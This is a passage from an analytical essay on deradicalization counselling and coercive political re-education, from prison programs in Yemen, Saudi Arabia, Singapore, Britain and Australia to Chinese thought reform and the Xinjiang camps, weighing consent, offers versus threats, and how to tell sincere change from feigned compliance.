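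The people these programs most need to reach are also getting younger. Mücke, von Reischach and West (2025) report in *Achieving Security and Disengagement through Cooperation* that far-right offences by people under 24 doubled in Germany between 2020 and 2024. They describe a more aggressive youth culture that has grown partly through digital networks. Only about 12 percent of EXIT-Germany's clients are 21 or younger, and half are between their mid-twenties and 30. This mismatch is partly deliberate, because the charity concentrates on committed militants and usually works with regional partners on younger cases. But a 16-year-old who has just found his first real friends in an extremist group may also take years to develop the doubts that would lead him to call.

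Funding for exit work is also uncertain. Wichmann and Benneckenstein (2018) explained in *Einmal Nazi, immer Nazi?* that the federal program "Live Democracy!" paid for only part of EXIT-Germany's work, and partners and donors supported the rest. The government is now reorganising that program. In May 2026 the Documentation Center on the NSU Complex (2026), which deals with a series of neo-Nazi murders, warned that about 200 projects could lose their funding by the end of the year. The umbrella body of German exit organisations had already signed an open letter about the overhaul, published by Das NETTZ (2026). Interrupted funding is especially awkward for exit work because a client who starts this year may still need his counsellor in three years.

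Mücke and colleagues find that people with a rigid far-right world view rarely use ordinary exit counselling. They want police and security agencies to help counsellors reach violent extremists who have shown no wish to leave, and their organisation, Violence Prevention Network, has run a project of this kind since 2020. They acknowledge that clients may lose trust if it is unclear what counsellors pass on to the agencies. A young man who meets a counsellor because the police arranged it also has little reason to believe he can refuse without consequences.

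## Counselling in custody and under supervision

A caller to an exit program can hang up and lose only the help. In counselling-based deradicalization, the counsellor works for or alongside an authority that controls something the person needs, usually release from prison but sometimes permission to stay out of it. Even if the conversations are as friendly as any at EXIT-Germany, the person has reason to think that someone with power over him will hear how they went. This affects what he says and how much his agreement to take part means.

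### Theological debates in Yemen

In August 2002 Yemen's president, Ali Abdullah Saleh, asked five senior clerics, led by Judge Hamoud al-Hitar, for help with imprisoned Islamists. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *Koranic duels ease terror*, al-Hitar began by challenging five al-Qaeda prisoners in Sanaa to a contest. If they could show that the Koran justified their ideas, he told them, "then we will join you in your struggle", but if the clerics won, the prisoners had to renounce violence. By al-Hitar's own consistent account, he did make this offer. The same bargain appears in a 2005 interview summarised in Jamestown Foundation's *Yemen’s Committee for Dialogue* and in *Talking to Terrorists Can Work*, a report by the news agency IPS. None of the three mentions a debate that the clerics lost, and it is hard to believe that a sitting judge would have taken up arms against his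 own government.

The debates followed a one-page manual that both sides had discussed and agreed on. It required courtesy, truthfulness and a return to common ground whenever the talks stalled. Only the Koran and the Sunnah, the recorded practice of the Prophet, counted as evidence. The clerics avoided American foreign policy, Palestine and Iraq because neither side was likely to change its mind about them. Al-Hitar listened first, then asked the prisoners for verses that permitted attacks on civilians. When they couldn't find any, he showed them verses that forbade such attacks. Prisoners who renounced violence after weeks of debate went free, with help finding work and a period of surveillance. By June 2005 Yemen had released 364 people.

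According to POV's *U.S. Policy in the Wake of 9/11*, the men promised not to fight the government, use Yemen as a base for operations abroad or kill foreigners. A man could make all three promises without being persuaded that his beliefs were wrong.

Khaled Alansi, a Yemeni human rights lawyer who represented several participants, described the program very differently, calling it a "joke" in The Christian Science Monitor's *Yemen aims to halt next generation of terrorists*. He said officials told prisoners what to believe and tortured those who refused. Nasser al-Bahri, one of the best-known graduates, later complained that the prison setting and the watching police had "tainted" his talks with al-Hitar. The Sana'a Center reports that some of the men Yemen released rejoined al-Qaeda. The accounts may all be accurate for different prisoners, but a prisoner who had heard of the torture could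 hardly treat even a courteous debate as a conversation between equals. The program closed in 2005 for lack of money and interest.

### The Saudi program

Saudi Arabia built a much larger program after a series of attacks in 2003. Boucek (2008), in *Counter Terrorism from Within*, counted about 150 clerics and scholars on its staff, and some 50 psychologists, psychiatrists and social scientists. Early on, prisoners refused to shake hands with the clerics, whom they considered "aides of infidels". The clerics tell each prisoner that they are independent scholars who do not work for the interior ministry, although the ministry runs the committee that sends them.

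At the first meeting the clerics only listen. Some prisoners recant after a single session of about two hours, but Boucek considers these cases atypical, since such people were usually looking for a way out already. Others take a six-week course, in which two clerics and a social scientist teach up to 20 men. The course covers ten subjects, including allegiance, self-esteem and the legal rules for jihad, and ends with an exam. Those who pass move to the next stage, which may lead to release, and those who fail repeat the course. Staff also assess the men in everyday conversation, partly to catch those who are pretending.

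The course teaches the state's version of Islam, in which only recognised scholars and authorities may approve a jihad and nobody may use violence to change the kingdom. So besides accepting that killing civilians is wrong, a prisoner has to accept the government's view of who may interpret his religion, which many peaceful critics of the Saudi state would reject.

The program also gives the men practical help. The Carnegie Endowment (2009) describes income for families whose breadwinner is in prison, and a halfway house to ease the men back into society. Khalid al-Hubayshi, one of the first graduates, has said he might have ended up in Iraq if the government had not helped him marry and get his job back.

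In return, the state expects the family to keep him out of trouble. Basra (2022), in *Review of Evidence*, reports that relatives must act as guarantors and pledge in public that the released man will not engage in extremism. If he does, he shames his father or brother and perhaps draws police attention to them, so he has a strong reason to behave whatever he believes. Boucek calls the approach "a combination of coercion and co-optation". The relatives' own consent is also doubtful. Staff of a Turkish program that Basra cites approached 424 families of imprisoned militants, and 408 cooperated. Many were probably glad to help, but a family may also fear that refusing would harm a son in prison.

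### Singapore's volunteers

Singapore's Internal Security Act allows the government to detain people without trial or put them under orders that restrict, for example, their movements and internet use. The Religious Rehabilitation Group, made up of volunteer Islamic scholars and teachers, has counselled detainees and people under these orders since 2003. It started with detained members of Jemaah Islamiyah, a Southeast Asian militant group, and their families. It later also counselled supporters of the Islamic State group (ISIS) and people who had radicalized themselves online.

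Officials consider progress in rehabilitation when they decide on release. The Internal Security Department's *Updates on terrorism-related cases under the Internal Security Act* (2023) announced the release of two men who had shown "good progress" and whom the department no longer considered a threat. One of them was released under a restriction order after four years in detention. Malay Mail (2021) reported that the authorities detained a former part-time religious teacher eight months after she received a restriction order in August 2020, because they had concluded that she had become even more radicalized. People under such orders have good reason to worry about how their opinions look to officials.

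The people under these orders now include children. In November 2025 the government placed a 14-year-old under a restriction order. He had begun watching ISIS videos at 12, according to the Internal Security Department's *Issuance of Restriction Order under the Internal Security Act against Singaporean youth* (2026). Between April and June 2026 the government detained three more young people, one of them 15. All three had prepared attacks, according to the department's *Issuance of Orders of Detention under the Internal Security Act*.

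Some of these young people have no single doctrine for a cleric to refute. In June 2026 Mohamed Bin Ali, the group's co-chairman, wrote for RSIS, a Singapore research school, about a 19-year-old who sympathised with Hamas, drew on material from forums for men who resent women, hated gay people and wanted to bring about the collapse of society. A counsellor could correct his idea of jihad without changing his other views. Ali thinks religious counselling is still necessary but no longer enough, and wants the scholars to work closely with psychologists and social workers. In May 2026 the group also opened a WhatsApp channel for religious lessons and warnings about extremist propaganda. Unlike the counselling, the channel reaches people who are under no order and can ignore it.

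### Britain's two programs

In Britain, some people can refuse counselling, while others can sometimes be required to attend. The Channel programme takes people whom a teacher, doctor, police officer or relative has referred because they seem at risk of being drawn into terrorism. A panel chaired by the local council decides whether to offer help, such as a mentor, therapy or support at school. The person must consent before any of this starts, and a parent normally consents for a child. If they decline, the police may still monitor the case.

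The Desistance and Disengagement Programme, which dates from 2016, works with people convicted of terrorism offences and with suspects under legal restrictions. They get a mentor, psychological support and advice on religion or ideology. Some join by choice, but officials can also make attendance a condition of living outside prison, and a person who stays away may face prosecution or go back inside. (Usman Khan, who killed two people near London Bridge in 2019, had taken part.)

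Basra reviewed 34 studies of prison programs around the world and found no evidence on whether compulsion helps or harms. None of the studies was a randomised trial, and only four used any kind of control group. British mentors attribute their results to trust and to the hours they spend with each person. That seems plausible, though few mentors would credit their success to the threat of recall to prison.

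### Whom detainees believe

A person has epistemic authority for someone else on a subject if her saying something gives him a reason to believe it, because he thinks she knows more than he does and will be honest with him. Most people see their doctor as this kind of authority. Al-Hitar compared his committee to doctors when he told IPS that it diagnosed its patients and treated them.

Many detainees are ready to accept such an authority because they recognize that they know little about their religion. Boucek reports that most participants in the Saudi program had little proper religious education and had met extremists while trying to become more devout. One man in an Australian program said of his time before prison, "Our teachers were YouTube." Another spoke approvingly of an imam who had studied in Saudi Arabia for eight years. In research that Basra cites, 95 percent of 43 current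 and former Indonesian detainees wanted counsellors who knew the religious teachings.

Detainees have to believe that a scholar is honest as well as learned. The early Saudi clerics knew plenty of theology, but the prisoners thought they were lying on the government's behalf. In a speech to volunteers, *Religious Rehabilitation Group Retreat* (Shanmugam, 2026), Singapore's home affairs minister said that the government would have no credibility if it tried to do their work. A state therefore needs scholars whom it trusts but whom prisoners do not regard as its employees. It also has to give the scholars time. In 2013 Indonesia brought three prominent anti-jihadist clerics from the Middle East into two prisons for a three-hour course. The prison service called it a success, but researchers who interviewed the detainees found no apparent effect.

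A detainee who believes the imam because the imam is learned may not have followed any argument. He has moved his trust from a preacher on YouTube to a better scholar, which is an improvement and often reasonable, since nobody can check everything for himself. But if he later meets a scholar who impresses him more and approves of violence, he will have few reasons of his own to resist. At their best, al-Hitar's debates guarded against this by making the prisoners look for the verses themselves.

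### How an Australian program works

The Community Integration Support Program in the Australian state of Victoria began in 2010 with people convicted of terrorism, and since 2014 it has also taken people who are not in prison. Imams provide religious mentoring, while other staff provide psychological care, family support and help with leaving prison. Clients can proceed slowly, and some told researchers that they spent the first months, or even the first year, testing whether the mentor was sincere.

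In *An Evidence-Informed Theory of Change for Facilitating Disengagement from Violent Extremism*, Spaaij, Iqbal and colleagues (2025) tried to explain how the program changes clients. They interviewed 52 people, 24 of them current or former clients, and examined annual assessments of 35 clients. In their account, a skilled mentor first earns the client's trust, and the client then takes the program seriously and uses the other services. Over time, he builds better relationships, copes better, and comes to reject violence as an answer to his grievances. One client credited the support as a whole, saying, "It's not really derad, it's you become a better Muslim."

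The assessments score each client on ideology, identity, social relations, coping, and whether he prefers to act without violence. The researchers counted a client as mostly improved if at least three of the five scores had risen since his first year.

| Comparison with year 1 | Clients with data | Mostly improved | Mostly worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year 2 | 26 | 10 | 1 |
| Year 3 | 21 | 11 | 1 |
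| Year 4 | 12 | 7 | 3 |

Spaaij and colleagues conclude that most clients show no substantial positive change until they have spent three or more years in the program. There were too few clients to put much weight on this finding. If one fewer had improved by the third year, those who improved would have been a minority. The study had no comparison group, and the panel that scored the clients included people from the program. Victoria Police paid for the research, and one of its five authors belongs to the Board of Imams, a partner in the research. The account of how change happens comes from the same interviews and assessments that support it, so it still needs to be tested on new clients. The slow pace is still believable because it fits what clients said about testing their mentors.

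Clients struggled most with coping. The researchers suggest that some found it hard to accept that they were serving long sentences for a cause they no longer believed in. A client in that position is worse off for having been persuaded, at least for a while, which is a good reason to have a psychologist as well as an imam.

CNA's *Pathways to Change* (2026), a summary for American practitioners, recommends building trust, involving families and keeping timelines flexible. The NSW Department of Communities and Justice's page *VIC Countering Violent Extremism Programs* describes the Australian program as voluntary, but 28 of the 35 clients had spent time in the prison system while taking part. The average client had a 15-year sentence, with no chance of parole for the first 11. Some joined for a free religious education, and some probably also considered how taking part might affect their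 chances of parole.

### Offers and threats

Consent given under strong pressure can still be valid. A patient with a burst appendix has no sensible alternative to surgery, but her consent still counts. Her consent would mean very little if a surgeon had poisoned her and then set terms for giving her the antidote. Similarly, when a prisoner agrees to counselling because he badly wants to go home, the validity of his consent depends partly on whether the state had a right to detain him.

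This is the difference between an offer and a threat. An offer gives the person something extra if he accepts and leaves him with everything he is owed if he refuses, whereas a threat takes away or withholds something he is owed unless he accepts. A landlord who will lower the rent if the tenant paints the flat is making an offer. If he politely says he won't repair the heating until the tenant paints the flat, he is still making a threat.

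Egypt shows how easily a state can present a threat as an offer. In the 1990s the leaders of the militant group Al-Gamaa al-Islamiyya renounced violence, then toured the prisons to persuade their followers. Basra lists easier family visits and an end to torture as concessions the prison service made to support the process. Easier visits can be an offer, but everyone is owed freedom from torture, so a prisoner who renounces violence to make the torture stop is giving in to a threat.

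**Parole.** Suppose a court gives Marco, the young man who joined Jonas's group for the fights, three years for his latest assault. Prisoners like him normally leave after two years if the parole board thinks the risk is acceptable. If the board lets him out six months earlier for completing counselling, that is an offer, because refusing leaves him with the usual date. But if it automatically treats refusal as a sign of danger and keeps him for the third year, he loses the judgment he was owed, one based on the evidence about him. Refusal is sometimes part of that evidence, but Marco never cared much about the ideology and might refuse simply because he finds the questions intrusive.

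Another question about conditions after release is whether the state demands attendance or agreement. The British program can send a man back to prison for missing appointments, but he is free to disagree with everything he hears at them. The Saudi exam requires the approved answers. Requiring an hour a week of a released offender's time may be a legitimate part of his sentence, but requiring him to hold a particular opinion is much harder to justify.

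Men with "blood on their hands" can complete the Saudi program but cannot earn early release by doing so. They have less to gain from pretending to have changed than almost anyone else in the program, so their reasons for taking part may be the most sincere.

**Detention without trial.** Al-Hitar's detainees had committed no crime under Yemeni law, according to the Jamestown Foundation, and officials realised that they would eventually have to try the men or release them. Because the men were owed one or the other, making their release depend on renouncing armed struggle was a threat. It remained a threat even though the clerics were polite and promised to change sides if they lost the debate, because a prisoner who won would presumably have stayed in custody.

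Singapore is harder to judge because its law permits the detention. If a detainee really was about to attack people, the state may hold him while he remains dangerous, and counselling gives him a way to show that he no longer is. But if the government is wrong about him, he is entitled to his freedom and should not have to regain it through counselling. A criminal trial would be the usual way to find out which is true, but in Singapore an advisory board reviews detention orders and no criminal court tests the evidence. The distinction between offers and threats is therefore not enough to judge whether Singapore's program is fair, because one first has to decide whether the detention is.

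When a British teacher refers a 14-year-old boy to Channel, the boy hasn't asked for it, and his parents decide whether to refuse. If he keeps his place at school when they refuse, Channel was an offer, but they may not see it that way. Parents who believe that refusing will lead to a visit from social workers will probably consent, even if nobody has told them this. Officials can't remove this fear completely, because social workers can intervene whenever they think a child is in serious danger. But officials can at least tell the parents in writing what will and won't happen if they refuse.

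A child in detention cannot refuse in a comparable way. Shanmugam tells worried Singaporean parents that a son in custody gets counselling and tuition and can finish his schooling. This is much better than leaving him without lessons, but a 15-year-old is owed an education anyway, so his schooling doesn't count as a benefit of detention.

### Is counselling milder than longer detention?

Defenders of these programs compare them with what would otherwise happen. Shanmugam asks parents to report a child who worries them, because detention and counselling are better than letting him kill people and then face the death penalty or, if he is under age, very long imprisonment. Yemen's government argued that locking up every militant would only create more discontent. Defenders reason that a dangerous person will lose his freedom anyway, so a program that gives him someone to talk to and a way out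 can only help him.

I would accept this for someone whom a court has convicted and who would otherwise serve the same sentence with nobody to talk to.

The comparison is less favourable for others, such as Yemen's detainees, who would otherwise have faced a trial or gone home. Weeks of debate in a cell are not mild compared with either.

Counselling can also lengthen detention for some of the people it is supposed to help. Suppose officials hold two men on the same evidence. One pretends to agree with his counsellor and is released after a year. The other admits that he still thinks his government is illegitimate, though he has no wish to hurt anyone, and is held for four years. Unlike a convicted prisoner with a fixed sentence, he does not know the latest date on which he will go home, and he could get out sooner by lying. A government that believes it can cure people may also become more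 willing to detain them on weak evidence, because it no longer thinks of detention as a punishment.

One remedy would be to stop counsellors from reporting what detainees tell them, and to have other officials decide on release based on what detainees have done. Detainees could then argue freely with the imams who counsel them. But the officials would lose the advice of the people who know the detainees best, which the Saudi program relies on to detect men who are pretending to have changed. That loss seems worth accepting for people whom no court has convicted, because the state has not shown that it has the right to hold them.

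## Coercive political re-education

Coercive re-education usually starts with a category of people, whereas the counselling programs in Saudi Arabia, Singapore and Britain start with suspicion of a particular person. The state confines people, or threatens to, largely because they belong to a class, a religion or a fallen government. It teaches them an approved doctrine and makes their release depend on showing the right beliefs.

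Most of these parts are common on their own. Armies confine recruits, and churches teach doctrine to people who are free to leave. The Saudi prison course has nearly all of them. It confines participants, teaches them an official version of Islam and gives them an exam, but it takes men whom the state suspects of militancy. If the interior ministry began sending everyone who prayed at certain mosques, the course would become coercive re-education even if the syllabus stayed the same.

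### Thought reform in the 1950s

After taking power in China in 1949, the Communist Party used what it called thought reform to try to change how students, intellectuals and prisoners thought, including some of the foreigners it had arrested. *Thought Reform and the Psychology of Totalism* (Lifton, 1961) reconstructs the experiences of 25 Westerners and 15 Chinese who went through it. Robert Jay Lifton, an American psychiatrist, interviewed them in Hong Kong in 1954 and 1955. The Westerners had come from prisons and the Chinese from "revolutionary universities", according to a review of the book by Barnabas Ministry, and he contacted many of them again in 1958. The interviews can show how the methods worked but not how often they succeeded, because everyone interviewed had left China, and students who had become contented Communists had little reason to leave.

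One of the Westerners was a French doctor whom Lifton calls Dr. Vincent. The police arrested him in Shanghai as a spy and put him in a small cell with Chinese prisoners who were further along in their reform. The prisoners stood around him and shouted at him to confess. Interrogators questioned him at night, and guards chained him so that he had to eat from his bowl like a dog. After about a week with almost no sleep, he began to invent a career in espionage. His captors soon rejected the story and made him go back over his real conversations with friends and describe them as passing intelligence. As he cooperated, they removed the chains and let him sleep, and he spent much of the next three years in group study.

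Each of these pressures made the others harder to resist. Isolation left Vincent with nobody to tell him that he wasn't a spy. His cellmates had to prove their own progress by helping with his, so they kept criticizing him even when no guard was present. Once he had written a confession, the officials could hold him to it, and he could no longer tell himself that he had only agreed passively. Rewards such as a night's sleep mattered much more to him in that cell than they would have to a free man.

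In *Thought Reform and the Psychology of Totalism*, Lifton also lists eight features for judging whether any environment resembles the one he had studied.

| Feature | In plain words |
|---|---|
| Milieu control | The authorities decide what people read, what they hear and whom they talk to. |
| Mystical manipulation | Organisers stage events that look spontaneous and claim to act for a higher purpose, such as history. |
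| Demand for purity | Everything is either good or evil, so everyone always has some evil left to remove. |
| Cult of confession | People must keep confessing, if necessary to things they did not do. |
| Sacred science | The doctrine counts as both holy and scientifically proven, so a doubter is wicked as well as mistaken. |
| Loading the language | Stock phrases such as "bourgeois mentality" end a discussion before it starts. |
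| Doctrine over person | When someone's own experience contradicts the doctrine, he has to reinterpret the experience. |
| Dispensing of existence | The group decides who has a right to exist, and outsiders can earn that right only by converting. |

A strict monastery or a small political party might have several of these eight features, so the list measures how closed an environment is and does not establish that anyone has committed a crime against the people inside. Physical confinement is not one of the features, though it makes milieu control much easier.

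### Small steps and a new vocabulary

In 1953 the psychologist Edgar Schein studied the same methods by interviewing American soldiers returning from Chinese prison camps in the Korean War. Global Dashboard's *Coercive persuasion* (2007), a blog post about this research, describes how the captors began with small requests. A prisoner might admit that America had faults, which any honest American could do. Next he would write and sign a list of them, then read it to a discussion group or on the radio. Most prisoners collaborated at some point by doing things that seemed trivial to them.

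The camps also ran essay contests with prizes as small as a few cigarettes or some fruit. A prisoner who wrote a pro-communist essay for so little may have found it easier to suppose that he partly meant it than if he had written it to save his life, which would have explained why he wrote it.

These methods produced far more collaboration than conversion. Schein's *Coercive Persuasion* (1961), written with Inge Schneier and Curtis Barker, notes the low rate of ideological influence among the prisoners of war. It therefore studies Western students, doctors, businessmen and missionaries who came out of Chinese prisons from 1953 onward, some of whom seemed to have changed much more. In *Kurt Lewin's Change Theory* (2014), Schein recalls that existing theories of attitude change seemed "trivial and superficial" beside what these people had experienced. He adapted a three-stage model from the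 psychologist Kurt Lewin.

1. **Unfreezing.** The captors weaken whatever holds a person's present beliefs in place. They use hunger, lack of sleep, fear and guilt, and they cut him off from people who share his beliefs.
2. **Changing.** The person looks for a way to make sense of his situation and finds one in the people around him. Often he changes what he means by a word more than what he thinks happened. A missionary who once wrote home about the price of rice can deny for months that he is a spy. If he accepts that a spy is anyone who tells foreigners about conditions in China, he can confess sincerely.
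3. **Refreezing.** The new beliefs settle if they fit the rest of his life and the people around him approve of them. His cellmates approved, but people at home usually did not, which is one reason to ask whether such converts stayed converted.

The model is useful but broad, because it would fit almost any lasting change of mind. Steven Hartung, the neo-Nazi leader whom EXIT-Germany helped, also went through all three stages when he began to doubt, found a counsellor and settled into a new life. But Hartung's doubts came from his own thinking and he sought help himself, whereas Vincent's captors deliberately caused his crisis and then offered the only way out.

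### Why "brainwashing" is a misleading word

The American journalist Edward Hunter introduced the word "brainwashing" as a translation of the Chinese *hsi nao*, "wash brain". It became a common name in the West for all Communist efforts to extract confessions and indoctrinate captives. According to *Coercive Persuasion*, the term also led researchers to look for one underlying mechanism, such as Pavlovian conditioning, that could explain why prisoners seemed to comply against their will. *Extreme Influence*, an encyclopedia article, notes that the media use the term more than scientists do, and it treats thought reform as a form of social influence.

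People outside prisons also confess to stop an argument, adopt the opinions of those they live with, and come to believe what they have repeatedly said in public. These changes don't require the secret technique that the word "brainwashing" suggests, one that works on the brain whatever the person thinks or does. Jonas's neo-Nazi group in Germany influenced him in much the same way, since all his friends came from the group and its members mocked him when he doubted. But he could move to another town, while a prisoner in Shanghai had to sleep beside his critics and face them again in the morning.

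Chains and sleep deprivation go beyond ordinary social pressure, and they can make people confess without persuading them. But a man kept awake for a week will agree to any doctrine, so exhaustion alone cannot explain why some prisoners came to believe the one their captors taught. To instill that belief, the captors relied on cellmates, study groups and confessions, while violence kept prisoners from escaping these influences.

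The term "brainwashing" also makes the methods sound more reliable than they were, as the results among prisoners of war show. Someone who expects an exotic technique may not recognise coercion in an ordinary classroom that students aren't allowed to leave.

### Vietnam after 1975

After North Vietnam won the war in 1975, the new government ordered South Vietnamese soldiers and officials to report for re-education. Most ordinary soldiers heard a few days of lectures and went home. Senior officers, who had been told to bring supplies for about a month, were held in camps for years, some for more than a decade. They attended political classes and wrote repeated accounts of their lives and crimes, but they spent most of their time clearing land, growing food and building their own camps, often hungry and sick. The government described this as mercy because it could have tried them for treason.

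How long a man was held in Vietnam's camps seems to have depended more on his rank and former job than on his opinions. If changing beliefs had been the main aim, a general who sincerely changed his mind in his first month should have gone home before a lieutenant who never did. The camps isolated potential opponents, punished them and made them work. They are a weak case of coercive re-education by the definition used here, since release depended only partly on belief. They are also poor evidence about whether forced persuasion works, because the authorities probably did not try very hard to persuade anyone.

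### Whom the authorities sent to the camps in Xinjiang

The campaign in Xinjiang combined doctrine, detention and labour on a much larger scale. Its rules defined extremism without requiring any connection to violence. OHCHR, the UN human rights office, describes a list of 75 signs of religious extremism that local authorities reportedly began handing out in December 2014. A few, such as inciting jihad, might worry any government. Others included a big beard on a young or middle-aged man, suddenly giving up drinking and smoking, and resisting "normal" activities such as football and singing competitions. The list also included "resisting current policies and regulations", so objecting to the campaign could count as extremism.

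One leaked spreadsheet, the Karakax List, shows how officials applied such criteria. It names 311 people from one district and gives the reasons for sending them to a centre. Some had too many children, wore a veil, or had applied for a passport but not left the country. Others had been born in certain years or were listed only as an "unsafe person". Former detainees gave OHCHR similar reasons, such as downloading WhatsApp, and some said officials had told them there was a quota to fill.

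The government has not published the number of detainees. Estimates cited by a UN committee in 2018 ranged from tens of thousands to more than a million. The Xinjiang Police Files, a leak published in May 2022, contain records on about 286,000 residents of Konasheher county. According to these records, a little over 12 percent of the county's ethnic minority adults were in some form of detention in 2018. OHCHR did not confirm a total, and it did not base any finding on a leak alone. It concluded that the centres had held a substantial proportion of the region's Uyghurs and other mostly Muslim minorities.

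### Software that drew up the lists

Officials found some of these people through a policing system called the Integrated Joint Operations Platform (IJOP), which combined data from checkpoints, facial-recognition cameras, phones and police questioning and flagged people as suspicious. Between January 2018 and February 2019, Human Rights Watch (2019) reverse engineered the mobile app that officers used to communicate with the system. The app prompted officers to enter details such as a person's blood type, education, recent travel and electricity-meter readings.

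The International Consortium of Investigative Journalists (ICIJ) obtained four secret bulletins from June 2017 about the system. According to one bulletin, the software produced the names of 24,412 "suspicious persons" in one week. Police sent 15,683 of them to camps and formally arrested another 706, together about two-thirds of the list. Police could not find some of the rest, while others had died and someone else was using their identity cards. The bulletin also described some students and officials as "difficult to handle". These are mostly practical obstacles to detaining people, and none is a finding that the software was wrong about someone.

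The system's signals included daily prayer, travel abroad and frequent use of a back door. Even a far better system would have flagged many innocent people, because terrorists are rare. Suppose that 1,000 of 10 million adults are planning attacks, and that software flags 900 of them and only 1 percent of innocent people. It would still flag about 100,000 innocent people, who would make up more than 99 percent of its list.

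An investigation could in principle have cleared them. But according to ICIJ, the documents told officials to make arrests in almost any circumstance unless they could rule suspicion out. It is very hard to prove that one is not planning a crime, and an officer who released the wrong person could expect more trouble than one who detained an innocent one. James Mulvenon, an intelligence contractor who examined the documents, told ICIJ that the platform substituted artificial intelligence for human judgment. It may be more accurate to say that officials still made the decisions but had little reason to disagree with the software. (Nobody outside the system has described its algorithm in full, so how intelligent it was is uncertain.)

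The software automated part of the selection by helping to decide who would have to attend the lessons, and it worked quickly enough to supply more than 15,000 detainees in a week. It did not argue with anyone about religion or politics.

### A day in the centres

ICIJ also obtained a November 2017 directive on how to run the camps, approved by Zhu Hailun, then Xinjiang's top security official. According to ICIJ's *Read the China Cables Documents*, the papers came through a chain of exiled Uyghurs, several experts confirmed they were authentic, and two people recognised Zhu's signature. The anthropologist Byler goes through the directive's 25 points in *A Xinjiang scholar's close reading of the China Cables*. Each detainee was to have a fixed bed, place in the queue and seat in class. Staff had to double-lock the dormitories and watch detainees even in the toilet. They were to teach Mandarin,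 law and job skills, much of it by video, and to organise "repentance and confession".

Former detainees described a harsher routine to OHCHR. They memorised party material, criticised themselves in front of others and sang patriotic songs, one of them said, "until our faces become red". The lights stayed on all night, and detainees took two-hour shifts watching their cellmates to make sure nobody prayed. Some were not allowed to speak Uyghur or Kazakh. Almost all described being given regular pills or injections without explanation. Two-thirds of the 26 former detainees reported treatment, including beatings with electric batons, that OHCHR considered torture or other ill-treatment, either in the centres or on the way there.

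Much as in Dr. Vincent's cell in Shanghai, the authorities first decided that a person was guilty and then had him name the crime. One man recalled that officials demanded a confession without telling him what he had done. Others had to choose their offences from a list of 72 or 75, often after months in detention and without a lawyer.

### Scoring thought

The directive required staff to score each detainee on "ideological transformation", study and obedience to the rules. These scores affected punishments, rewards, family visits and release. Detainees were to move through three zones, from "very strict" through "strict" to "general management", and only people in the last zone could qualify to leave.

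Staff could not observe ideological transformation directly, so they had to use substitutes, such as a standardised test. Byler points out that many detainees could barely read Uyghur or Chinese, so a farmer who agreed with the lesson might still fail because of his Chinese. Scores also depended partly on people outside. If relatives in the village complained that someone had disappeared, this could count against the detainee. Their complaints were not evidence of his beliefs, but the rule gave them a strong reason to keep quiet.

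The directive also set conditions for what it called completion:

- The original offence had to be light.
- The person had to have stayed at least a year, though some former detainees got out sooner.
- He needed the required scores and a place in the general-management zone.
- A team of staff and the IJOP software both had to find no new problems.

Several levels of officials then had to approve the case. The Irish Times reported that people who met the conditions were to begin three to six months of intensive skills training instead of being released. Officials would then assign them to work, and the local police were to watch them for another year.

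Under these rules, someone who sincerely accepted the doctrine on his first day would still have spent a year in the camp and longer under supervision. That suggests that, as in Vietnam, belief was not the only aim. But the Chinese authorities put much more effort into teaching and testing than labour or punishment alone would have required. They seem to have wanted people to believe the doctrine, but to have been willing to accept people who only behaved as if they did.

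The rules did little to help detainees because nobody told them how long they would stay. OHCHR's interviewees had spent between two and 18 months in the centres. "The worst thing was that you never knew when you would be let out," one said. Without a release date, detainees had to guess what would satisfy the staff and keep doing it, whereas a prisoner who knows his release date can keep his opinions to himself and wait.

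### The Chinese government's account

The government describes the centres as schools, set up in response to years of attacks by separatists and extremists. In its account, the state punished serious crimes in court and treated minor offenders with compassion, giving them deradicalization and free courses in Mandarin, law and a trade. It says the trainees' personal freedom was "fully guaranteed", that they could go home regularly and take leave to look after their children, and that Xinjiang has had no terrorist attack since 2016. It also compares the centres with deradicalization programs in Western countries.

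China's embassy in London called the leaked papers "pure fabrication and fake news". When OHCHR published its assessment in August 2022, China's UN mission said the assessment was based on "disinformation and lies fabricated by anti-China forces", according to the South China Morning Post's *China may have committed crimes against humanity in Xinjiang, UN says*.

Some of this account is true. Riots in the regional capital in 2009 killed nearly 200 people, most of them Han Chinese, and from 2013 Uyghur attackers killed dozens of civilians in several Chinese cities. But the claim that trainees were free to leave does not fit the government's own 2019 white paper, which describes residential centres and referral by courts or security officials. None of the former detainees OHCHR interviewed had been able to leave or go home for a visit.

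The absence of attacks, if real, also proves less than the government suggests. Over the same period, the authorities set up checkpoints throughout the region, confiscated passports and detained a large share of the adults in some counties, which could have stopped attacks without changing anyone's mind.

### After the centres

In December 2019 an official announced that all the trainees had "graduated". In 2022 the UN human rights office (OHCHR) could not confirm that the centres had closed, and it warned that the laws behind them remained in place. It found that the detentions were arbitrary and the reports of torture credible, and concluded that the treatment of Uyghurs and others may amount to crimes against humanity. In August 2024 it said that many of the problematic laws and policies were still in force.

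By then much of the detention had moved into ordinary prisons. Courts in Xinjiang gave 8,136 people sentences of more than five years, including life and death sentences, in 2016, and 86,655 people sentences of five years or more in 2017. The figures do not separate terrorism and extremism from other crimes, but the court decisions that OHCHR examined include severe punishments for minor religious conduct. Outside investigators still have little access to the region, so it is difficult to know how many people were in custody in 2025 and 2026 or whether any re-education centre was still operating. Even if the centres have all closed, someone sentenced to ten years in 2017 will remain in prison until 2027 unless released early.

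## Sincere change and feigned compliance

Staff in the Xinjiang centres had to score detainees on "ideological transformation", which nobody can observe. Counsellors in every program face the same difficulty, but it is worst where the person asking about someone's beliefs can also keep him locked up. Four men could go home from the same detention centre after a year, none having defended his old cause in months, and still hold very different beliefs.

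| Outcome | What he believes in custody | What he says in custody | After the pressure ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed belief | The new view | The new view | He keeps it, even among old friends |
| Silence | The old view | Nothing either way | He may start talking again |
| Feigned agreement | The old view | The new view | He drops the act once it is safe |
| Belief that lasts only while the pressure does | The new view | The new view | He drifts back |

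A perfect lie detector would catch a prisoner who feigns agreement, but it would pass one whose new belief is about to fade, because he still means what he says. Silence is harder to interpret, since a quiet prisoner may be hiding his old opinions from the guards, or he may have given them up and be hiding that from his cellmates.

To expose feigned agreement, researchers need to let people answer without consequences. One method is to ask half of a group how many of four harmless statements they agree with, but not which ones. The other half gets the same four plus "armed struggle is sometimes justified". If the first half agrees with 2.0 statements on average and the second with 2.3, then about 30 percent of the second half probably agreed with the extra statement, and nobody has had to reveal their own answer to it. This method can test a program, but a parole board cannot use it to identify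 which prisoners are lying.

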